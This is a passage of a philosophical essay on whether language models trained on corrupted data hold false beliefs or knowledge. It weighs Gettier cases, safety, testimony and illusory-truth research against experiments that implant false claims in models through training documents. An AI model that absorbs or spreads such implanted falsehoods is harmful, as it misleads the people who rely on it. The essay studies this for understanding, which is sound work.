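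People can be inconsistent in a similar way. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled having believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He thought his beliefs were divided into separate fragments, which guided him on different occasions and never at the same time. On this account, one fragment guides the model when it calculates and another when it checks a text.

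When Lewis noticed that his beliefs conflicted, he gave up part of the combination. Somewhat similarly, when the researchers showed the models the false and true accounts side by side and asked which was right, the models mostly rejected the egregious claims. But their weights stay the same until someone retrains them, so a model that has just recognised the inverse-cube law as false will presumably use it again when given a physics problem in a new conversation.

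It makes sense to speak of divided belief only if each fragment affects a reasonable range of the model's answers. The gravity model's false fragment seems to qualify, because implanted beliefs about gravity also affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The false capitals qualify less well, because they determined how the models finished certain sentences and affected later steps mainly once the models had written them down. It seems better to say that these models had several stored associations, some with Paris and some with Berlin, and no single belief about the capital. A representationalist could still call each association a small belief, but would then have to say that a model has a separate belief for almost every way of asking a question.

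The Kansas model is the best candidate for an ordinary false belief. It maintained the false result when told to doubt it and in debate. On claims of that grade, models trained in the same way also acted differently from a model that was only pretending. On a dispositional or interpretationist view, this seems to be enough for belief, unless language models have no beliefs at all. A representationalist should be more cautious, because the stricter probe still detected two of the five implanted events of that grade.

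The model that answers "Berlin" because of its corpus could resemble either the Kansas model or the models in the guessing game. If textbooks, travel guides and news reports all treated Berlin as the capital of France in different ways, the model would probably apply the error in many contexts and maintain it when challenged. If the error came mostly from one sentence, the model might complete that sentence with "Berlin" but still direct a traveller to Paris for the French parliament.

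## When a correct answer falls short of knowledge

A model trained on bad data can also give the right answer. Suppose that 51 pages in a corpus name Paris as the capital of France and 50 name Berlin, and that the model answers "Paris". It may give this answer in every context and defend it when challenged. But if the program that collected the pages had picked up one more Berlin page and one fewer Paris page, the model might have defended "Berlin" just as firmly. Many philosophers would say that the model's answer is correct only by luck and therefore isn't knowledge.

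### True beliefs that are not knowledge

On a traditional analysis, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Gettier (1963) showed in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* that these conditions are not enough. In one case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge.

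Requiring that knowledge not rest on a false belief would exclude Smith's case, since he reasons from a false belief about Jones. But Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes a case in which no one reasons from a false belief. Henry is driving through the countryside, sees a barn in plain view and believes that it is a barn. He does not know that the district is full of papier-mâché facsimiles that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happens to be looking at a real barn. Goldman thinks we would be strongly inclined to deny that Henry knows it is a barn, because he could not have told it from a facsimile.

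Facsimiles are always possible, but Goldman argues that their presence in the district makes the possibility relevant. He asks whether it would still be relevant if the only facsimiles were in Sweden, and leaves the question open. He suspects that the word "know" doesn't settle which alternatives a person must be able to rule out. Some philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, think Henry does know.

### Reliability and safety

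One way to exclude lucky guesses is to look at how a belief came about. Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) argues that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Good eyesight and clear memories are reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork are not. The process need not be perfect, and Goldman doesn't specify how often it must produce true beliefs.

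Henry's eyesight is reliable, so his case seems to need a condition beyond reliability. Pritchard (2012), in *In defence of modest anti-luck epistemology*, requires that a belief be safe, meaning it is true and could not easily have been false, given the basis on which the person formed it. To test this, we imagine slightly different situations in which the person forms the belief in the same way, and ask whether it is still true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Sosa and Timothy Williamson allow no errors in any close situation. Pritchard allows a few errors, but none in the closest situations.

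A belief can be extremely probable without being safe. Pritchard imagines two people whose lottery tickets have lost. Lottie believes hers has lost, and her only reason is that the odds against it were a million to one. Luttie believes hers has lost because she read the result in a reliable newspaper. Newspapers misprint results more often than once in a million, yet Luttie seems to know that she has lost and Lottie does not. Pritchard's explanation is that Lottie would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently, while Luttie would have been wrong only if several careful people had made mistakes.

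### A gull by the sea

An image classifier that relies only on the background correctly answers "waterbird" when shown a gull on the sea. Pritchard's example of Roddy is similar. Roddy mistakes a hairy dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, but only because a real sheep is standing out of sight behind the dog.

The classifier's reliability depends on how we describe what it does, a problem that Goldman raises for his own theory. On the training images of the Waterbirds dataset, the rule would have these success rates:

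| Description of the process | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sorting pictures by background | 95% |
| Calling any bird on water a waterbird | 85% |
| Calling any bird on land a landbird | 98% |

On the test images, the first figure would fall to 50%. Goldman would count successes in realistic circumstances, but he admits that the ordinary idea of justification is vague about which circumstances those are.

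The answer about the gull is also unsafe in Waterbirds, because the dataset contains landbirds on water, any of which the classifier would have called a waterbird. But suppose someone installs the same classifier on a buoy far out at sea, where landbirds never come. Its answers there could not easily be false, so they are safe. Does it know that it has seen a waterbird?

People can know things by relying on their surroundings. In another of Pritchard's examples, Ernie drops a bag down a rubbish chute and knows a moment later that it is in the basement, although he hasn't looked. He knows that the chute is well maintained and has never failed. The classifier, by contrast, has no information about which birds live at sea, and its success is due to whoever chose the buoy. Pritchard holds that safety is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. Similarly, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out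 in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models can be "right for the wrong reasons" on tests when a superficial pattern happens to match the correct answers.

### Fifty-one pages to fifty

A language model's luck can be more like Henry's. The pages that name Paris are a perfectly good source, but there are many false ones around them. Suppose, to keep things simple, that a corpus has 101 pages about each country's capital and that the model gives whichever answer most of them give. In all four of the following corpora, it correctly answers "Paris":

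| Pages on France | Pages on other countries | Reliable about capitals? | Safe about France? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 Paris, 6 Berlin | nearly all right | yes | yes |
| 51 Paris, 50 Berlin | nearly all right | yes | no |
| 95 Paris, 6 Berlin | mostly wrong | no | disputed |
| 51 Paris, 50 Berlin | about half right | no | no |

The second row shows that a reliable process can produce an unsafe answer. The third row is disputed because philosophers disagree about which errors make an answer unsafe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes local reliability, which concerns situations like the one in question, from global reliability, which concerns a method across many or all of its uses. On Sosa's version of safety, only errors about France's capital matter, so the answer is safe. On some of Williamson's versions, errors about other things matter too.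 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. Pat's belief that oranges are fruits is true, but the next card reads that America is a province of Australia. Williamson's stricter standard seems right for Pat, who is much like a model that repeats whatever appears on most pages.

The totals alone do not determine whether an answer is safe, because it also matters how easily the corpus could have been different. Suppose that a fraction p of all web pages about France's capital name Paris, the rest name Berlin, and a program collects n of them at random. If p is close to one half, the probability that most of the collected pages name Paris is roughly

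Φ((2p − 1)√n),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. With p = 0.51, this is about 58% for 101 pages and 98% for 10,001. In a typical sample of the larger size, about 100 pages would have to change sides before Berlin won.

This assumes that the pages are independent. If the 10,001 pages were copies of only 101 originals, each copied about equally often, the probability would fall back to 58%, and changing one original could reverse the result. So when many sites repeat the same error, an answer can be unsafe even if it is true.

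A correct answer can also be a matter of luck because many chatbots choose each word at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Berlin" 0.4, a user who gets the right answer could easily have got the wrong one.

### Relying on what others have written

Most of what a language model learns comes from human writing, so it is in a similar position to someone who relies on testimony. Reductionists about testimony, following David Hume, hold that hearers need independent reasons to trust a speaker, such as having found similar reports to be true. Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that hearers may accept what they are told unless they have a reason to doubt it.

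A model trained only on text can hardly meet the reductionist standard, because it can check reports only against other reports. It can learn that some sources agree better with the rest of the corpus, as the models of Krasheninnikov and colleagues did, but this agreement is a reason to trust those sources only if the rest of the corpus is mostly accurate. A model that runs programs or controls a robot can check a few claims without relying on other reports.

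Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare how several definitions of knowledge would apply to language models and propose tests that suit the reductionist standard. Researchers could trace an answer to the training documents that support it, and check whether the model can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. The results so far are mixed. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested models on evidence that varied in features such as the credibility of its source and whether it was right by coincidence. The models were accurate and confident when the evidence was true, but responded inconsistently when pieces of evidence conflicted.

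The anti-reductionist standard looks easier to meet, but a hearer must still notice reasons for doubt. Language models often fail to do this during training. Slocum and colleagues found that their models accepted most of the false claims despite warnings in the documents. A person who ignored such a warning would not gain knowledge from the document, even if its contents happened to be true.

Even a careful hearer may be surrounded by unnoticed falsehoods. Suppose that Luttie buys the only accurate newspaper from a stand where every other paper carries a hoax result. She could easily have picked up another one, so her belief is no longer safe. A model trains on everything its developers collect rather than on a single paper, so false pages in the corpus threaten its knowledge mainly when they nearly outweigh the true ones.

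False pages outside the corpus can matter too. If a developer's filter dependably removes hoaxes, the model could not easily have learned from them. But if 1,000 Berlin pages are missing only because a server was down during collection, they are like facsimiles just around the next bend, and the model's true answer is unsafe however clean its corpus looks. As with the facsimiles in Sweden, it is less clear how far away a falsehood must be before it stops mattering. Fake papers about an eye disease surely don't affect whether a model knows the capital of France, but they may affect what it knows about other eye diseases.

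### Conclusions that survive a false premise

The philosopher Ted Warfield argued in 2005 that a single false premise does not always prevent knowledge. If it did, that would be a serious problem, since most large corpora contain errors. In his best-known example, a speaker counts 53 people at a talk and concludes that 100 handouts will be enough. The speaker counted someone twice and there are only 52 people, but the speaker still seems to know that there are enough handouts.

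Smith's belief about the coins also came from a false premise, so we need to explain how the two cases differ. Safety explains this quite well. The speaker might easily have counted 51 or 54, and the conclusion would still have been true, whereas Smith would have been wrong if he had been carrying nine coins. Some philosophers reply that the speaker really relies on the true belief that there are roughly 53 people. In a neural network, researchers could test something like this by shifting the state that stores the number and checking whether the conclusion changes.

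Some errors in training data are harmless in the same way. If a corpus gives the distance from Paris to Berlin as 900 kilometres when it is about 880, a model can still know that nobody could walk that far in a day. Random labels that cancel out do even less harm, because the network's answer may not depend on them.

Whatever its size, an error is more likely to be harmless if the false figure would have changed along with the true one. The speaker's count was wrong, but it depended on how many people were in the room. From the false posts about the Australian bushfires, a model might infer that police charged more than ten people with deliberately lighting fires, which is true. But the posts' figure came from a count of people who had faced legal action of any kind, so it could have been the same if police had charged only five of them over deliberately lit fires.

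A model can also reach a correct answer by chance when it reasons from a false premise. If false pages in its training data lead it to believe that Berlin is the capital of France, it may infer that people in France pay in euros. This is correct, but if those pages had named Warsaw, the model would have inferred that people there pay in złoty.

### Knowledge and the missing believer

On the traditional analysis of knowledge, a system without beliefs knows nothing, however reliable its answers are. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that 54% of the philosophers said language models do not know things, while 11% said they do.

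Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that models work very differently from human minds, and that the models' outputs fit the facts only when the probabilities happen to coincide with them. But "happen" seems too strong when the training corpus is accurate. If people write "Paris" because Paris is the capital of France, and the model answers "Paris" because people write it, the match is not a coincidence.

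Others are more willing to attribute knowledge to models. *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models* attributes a form of it to them, though perhaps not justified true belief. In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) consider whether some alternative form of knowledge might suit them. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models come close to meeting the requirements of externalist reliabilism. On this kind of view, which Goldman shares, a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer cannot give reasons for it. This still requires a believer, and Cappelen and Dever, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, argue that chatbots literally answer questions and that doing so requires beliefs and intentions.

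Assessing a model's answers doesn't require settling this dispute. *The Polite Liar* (2025) denies that models have beliefs but evaluates their outputs as knowledge claims. If a chatbot with no access to tracking data writes "Your package arrives Tuesday", the claim is unjustified whether or not the model believes it, and presumably even if the package arrives on Tuesday. The definitions of reliability and safety can be adapted by replacing "belief" with "answer". A developer could then estimate safety by training several copies of a model on slightly different samples of the web and counting how often the answer changes.

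However, measuring reliability requires deciding what the answers are about. The background classifier's 95% score would rise to about 100% if its outputs were about backgrounds. Similarly, a model trained on the swapped corpus is reliable if its word "Japan" refers to France, but not if it refers to Japan.

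## How far these errors resemble false beliefs in people

In many psychology experiments on how people pick up falsehoods, participants read a list of statements, some of them false, and later say which ones are true. This is a little like training a model on a corpus that contains errors. If false text affects models and people in similar ways, dispositionalists and interpretationists have more reason to say that the models end up with false beliefs. Representationalists will also want to know whether similar processes produce the similar behaviour. The studies of people and of models used different tasks and measures, so we can compare their patterns but not the sizes of their effects.

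### Repetition

In 1977, Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements over several sessions. Some statements came up repeatedly and others only once. According to *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect*, people rated the repeated statements higher, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect with a statistic called Hedges' g, which is roughly

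g = (average rating of repeated statements − average rating of new ones) / standard deviation of the ratings.

After correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, repetition raised truth ratings by an average of 0.37 standard deviations (g = 0.37). If ratings on a six-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be just over half a point. If the ratings were also normally distributed, a random repeated statement would be rated higher than a random new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

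The exact figure is uncertain because Ye and colleagues had to estimate a missing standard deviation for 136 of the 366 results, and different assumptions gave values of g from 0.35 to 0.44. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021) had planned a meta-analysis for *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* but dropped it because too many papers left out the necessary numbers.

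The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign that the statement is true. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing* points out that this inference is often reasonable, because people tend to choose trustworthy company and reliable newspapers, so a claim they have encountered before is more likely to be true than one they haven't. The inference stops being reasonable when an advertiser repeats a misleading claim. Fluency therefore works much like a classifier's shortcut. Researchers have reversed the effect by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood, which suggests that it depends partly on a learned correlation.

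Repetition affects language models too. In Krestnikov's experiments, a model favoured a false rule more strongly when more of the solutions in its training corpus followed that rule. But the loss function directly rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its corpus, so the effect does not require repeated claims to feel easier to process. If that feeling explains the effect in people, the resemblance is probably only in behaviour.

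The two cases look more alike under a second explanation, Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory. On this theory, reading a statement forms links in memory between the things it mentions, repetition strengthens those links, and people judge a statement true when the linked items fit together. Training a model also strengthens associations, by changing its weights. If the theory is right, repetition might work in people and models through a loosely similar mechanism.

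### Warnings

The effect depends a great deal on what people do when they first see a statement. Ye and colleagues found:

| At first exposure, people... | g |
|---|---|
| read the statements passively | 0.47 |
| did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting they were | 0.42 |
| judged whether they were true | 0.10 |
| got no sign of whether they were true | 0.43 |
| got a sign that they were false | −0.18 |

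The negative number means that repeated statements seemed less true than new ones. General warnings that some statements might be false made no significant difference, whether they came before the first reading (0.34 with a warning, 0.44 without) or before the final test (0.38 with, 0.37 without).

Cues that particular statements were false varied in their effect. Feedback at the end of the first phase produced a strong reversal (−1.12), while simple labels such as "disputed" had no reliable effect (0.04). These figures rest on only seven and five results, respectively. The subgroup figures also don't adjust for other differences between the studies, so Ye and colleagues present the reversal as a description of existing studies, not as an established effect of the cues.

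The disclaimers that Slocum and colleagues put in their training documents had little effect on whether models believed most of the false claims, just as general warnings and labels have little effect on what people believe. But their longer disclaimer listed the false claims one by one, and people who learn exactly which statements are false are usually better at rejecting them than those models were.

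Timing also matters in a similar way for people and models. How people first read a false statement seems to matter more than warnings when they are tested. Telling models to scrutinise a claim after they had been trained on it also did little, but training them on conversations that openly called for pretence kept them from accepting it. The similarity seems to be only in behaviour, because judging a statement probably prompts people to recall what they know about the subject, whereas an instruction to pretend gives a model another way to predict the false answers.

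A false sentence may affect people's memory even when they notice that it is false. In *Correction of Evident Falsehood Requires Explicit Negation*, Weil, Schul and Mayo (2019) had people read either "honey is made by butterflies" or "honey is not made by butterflies", then tested their memory for "bees" and "butterflies". Nearly everyone knows that bees make honey, yet across five experiments of this kind, memory for the right answer, relative to the wrong one, was generally weaker after false sentences than after negated ones. Readers apparently rejected the false sentence without thinking of the correct one. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues' models could recognise a document as false when asked and still give the false answer elsewhere.

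### Corrections

People often keep relying on a claim after learning it was false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert, people read that a warehouse fire had started near a closet containing paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the paint or gas when they explained features of the fire.

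*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes one explanation, in which a question brings the familiar claim to mind automatically, while remembering the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. This raises the worry that corrections could backfire by making false claims more familiar. For example, saying that vaccines do not cause autism means mentioning vaccines and autism together. A correction backfires if it leaves people believing the claim more than they did before, or more than people who had never heard the claim.

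Ecker and colleagues looked for this familiarity backfire effect where it seemed most likely, with claims that were new to participants. In their first experiment, one group saw only the claims, another only fact-checks, a third both and a fourth neither. Each fact-check repeated the claim and marked it "TRUE" or "FALSE" without giving reasons, because reasons would have made the correction easier to remember. Participants answered questions a week later, when memory of the correction should have faded more than familiarity with the claim. The questions tested indirectly whether they were relying on the claims.

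The results varied somewhat across three experiments with 1,718 participants, but overall they were substantial evidence against backfire. People who had seen a false claim only in its correction were no more misled than people who had never seen it. Other studies that Ecker and colleagues review found that corrections work better when they repeat the false claim, perhaps because seeing the claim and its correction together makes the conflict obvious.

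Language models can also keep repeating a claim after a correction, but often for a simpler reason than people do. A chatbot usually keeps no trace of a user's correction once the conversation ends, whereas a person under continued influence may have both the claim and the correction in memory and recall the wrong one.

Correcting a model by further training is a better parallel to correcting a person, but the results look different. Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models rarely picked the false capitals, and some could no longer play the guessing game, which seems more like damage than the lingering influence of a false belief.

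### Prior knowledge

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, found that repeating a statement made it seem truer to people even when they knew it was false. They used statements that contradict common knowledge, such as "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth". Psychologists had long assumed that repetition only works on statements whose truth people are unsure about.

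They also compared two accounts of how people judge a statement. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the probability that they accept the statement because it feels easy, and G the probability that they guess "true" if neither happens. For a false statement, the probability of answering "true" is

- (1 − K)[F + (1 − F)G] if people consult their knowledge first;
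- F + (1 − F)(1 − K)G if the feeling of ease comes first.

Suppose people have a 95% chance of knowing that a false statement is false (K) and a 50% chance of answering "true" when they guess (G). Suppose also that repetition raises the chance that they call it true because it is easy to process (F) from 20% to 30%. If they use their knowledge first, the share of "true" answers barely changes, from 3% to 3.25%. If they rely on ease first, it rises from 22% to about 32%. Fazio and colleagues found that the second account fitted their data better.

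Shechter and Klauer (2025) objected to the comparison in *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*. The first account had assumed that knowledge is as easy to use against a false statement as in support of a true one. When they dropped this assumption, the two accounts fitted seven existing datasets about equally well. Some of the "known" falsehoods in the 2015 study were also not very well known, since a statement qualified if at least 60% of an earlier group had answered correctly.

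A new experiment with 198 people added falsehoods that almost anyone would reject. Repetition still made these seem slightly truer, but less than it did for plausible falsehoods or true statements. The knowledge-first account fitted the results well and the other did not. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a helpful or irrelevant hint before each statement. The knowledge-first account again fitted better, though not very well, and helpful hints did not reduce the effect of repetition. So people probably do use their knowledge first, but it doesn't fully protect them from the effect of repetition.

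Knowledge partly protects language models too. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, training on a false claim tended to implant it less fully if the model had assigned it a low probability beforehand.

People can also answer wrongly while still having the right answer in memory. Weil and colleagues describe a typical finding in which people correctly name the Pacific as the largest ocean, read a text that names the Atlantic, and then answer "the Atlantic". Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu's Qwen model preferred the false capital in direct tests but usually picked the true one in the game. The same mechanism may well explain both results, with the question determining which of two competing associations produces the answer, but neither experiment tests for this.

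### Remembering where a claim came from

Source monitoring is working out where a memory came from, such as whether one saw an event or only heard about it. It matters for false beliefs because someone who remembers a claim but forgets it came from an unreliable website has lost a reason to doubt it.

*Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024) reports four experiments with 773 people. Participants saw trivia statements, then saw them again among new ones and said whether they had known each statement before the experiment. Repetition led people to believe they had already known things they had only just read, according to The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories*.

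People lose track of sources they once knew, but a language model may never have had this information, because training changes the weights without recording which document prompted each change. A model can learn that a newspaper reported something if the text says so, but this is one more fact about the world, not a memory of having read the newspaper. If a model that had learned from corrupted data that Berlin is the capital of France were asked where it learned this, it could only give a plausible answer. This resembles a person's forgetting a source only in behaviour.

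A learner can give more weight to reliable sources even without remembering individual ones, as young children do. In a 2007 experiment by Pasquini, Corriveau, Koenig and Harris, three- and four-year-olds watched two people name familiar objects, one more accurately than the other. The two then gave different names for an unfamiliar object. The four-year-olds tended to accept the more accurate person's name for it, even when that person had been right only 75% of the time and the other 25%. The three-year-olds did so only when one of the two had made no mistakes.

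Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models did something similar when they made more use of definitions marked with a string that had proved reliable. Both the children and the models learned more about new things from sources that had been accurate about familiar ones, and both might do this by learning which cues go with accuracy. But the children could see the ball or cup being named, whereas the models could check a definition only against other text. A child surrounded by people who all called a ball a shoe would still see which objects they called shoes.

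Adults can use sources to judge statements too. In some of the experiments that Ye and colleagues reviewed, participants had a cue to which sources were unreliable, such as a rule that every statement in a female voice was false. These cues clearly reversed the illusory truth effect (−0.73, from 16 results). However, earlier studies suggest that the benefit may depend on people recalling the source when they judge the statement.

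### Spread to related beliefs

If people rate a sentence as truer after seeing it repeated, that is weak evidence that they believe it, since familiarity alone could raise the rating. Someone who believes a claim should also tend to accept what follows from it and reject what conflicts with it. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) tested whether a brief encounter with a false statement has these further effects.

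They wrote 24 false premises and paired each with a statement it either supported or contradicted. One premise was that the Tour de France had taken place every year since 1903, which falsely implies that it continued during the world wars. Another was that no American astronaut had died since the Challenger disaster in 1986, which conflicts with the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003.

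The contradicted statements are the crucial test. Familiarity with the subject could explain why people rate the statement about Columbia as truer, but it could hardly explain a lower rating, which would suggest that they had drawn an inference from the premise.

In all three experiments, seeing a premise raised the ratings of statements it supported and lowered those of statements it contradicted, even though participants knew the premises might be false. In a simplified analysis of "true" and "false" answers, a supporting premise multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by about 1.3 in the first two experiments and 1.15 in the third, and a contradicting premise divided them by the same amounts. The third result was within the margin of error, but the main analysis, which used the full six-point scale, found a small effect.

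Mikell and Powell conclude that people partly believed the premises just from reading them. They had considered another explanation in an earlier report, *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* (2022). Participants may have remembered a premise but forgotten that it came from a quiz, and so treated it as something they had learned elsewhere. This failure of source monitoring would still have left them with a false belief by the time they answered. The effect was much weaker than ordinary learning. In the first experiment, it was about a third as large as among people who had been told the premises were facts.

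Models vary more than Mikell and Powell's participants did in how far a false belief spreads to related conclusions. Slocum and colleagues' models used an implanted oven temperature to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, which takes a longer chain of reasoning than anything in Mikell and Powell's experiments. But Tian and Rizoiu's models, after training on hundreds or thousands of sentences about false capitals, hardly ever gave the false city's currency when asked directly. People show a little of this spread after reading one sentence about the Tour de France.

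The difference may come from whether the learner can reason from the new sentence. Adults who have just read that a race is held every year can infer that it must have been held in 1916. A language model can also reason from a sentence in its prompt, but it may not be able to reason in the same way from one that only changed its weights. This would explain why the models drew more of the consequences once they had written the false capital down. The false beliefs in Slocum and colleagues' models could have spread for a different reason, since their varied documents may have stated many of the consequences directly.

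### Thousands of documents

Participants in these experiments usually saw a false statement once or a few times. Slocum and colleagues' models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. At roughly three words per four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 to 250 hours to read them.

This makes the typical participant a poor match for the Kansas model, which defended its false account of the vote in a debate. A closer match would be a pupil whose history textbooks had all given the same false account for years. Such a pupil might also defend it against a stranger and largely ignore a general warning. So the models' firmness does not by itself distinguish them from people, because years of schooling may also affect people very differently from a few seconds' reading.

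People also seem to need fewer examples than models do to learn a claim. They can remember a surprising claim after reading it once, and Mikell and Powell's participants apparently drew conclusions from one within the same session. The models in these training experiments usually needed many examples, although they could use a claim immediately if it was in the prompt. Reading a statement in an experiment may therefore be more like receiving a prompt than like training, which would make the two kinds of error less directly comparable than they first appear.

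People can also check their beliefs by looking, asking and acting. Someone who doubts a report about a nearby fire can walk over and look at the building, or ask a neighbour who was there. Some chatbots can search the web, but Slocum and colleagues' models tended to accept whatever the search returned. A person who believes that cakes bake at 450°F will probably drop the belief after burning one or two. A model trained on the same claim can repeat it to thousands of cooks, and their burnt cakes won't change its weights unless a developer trains it on their complaints.
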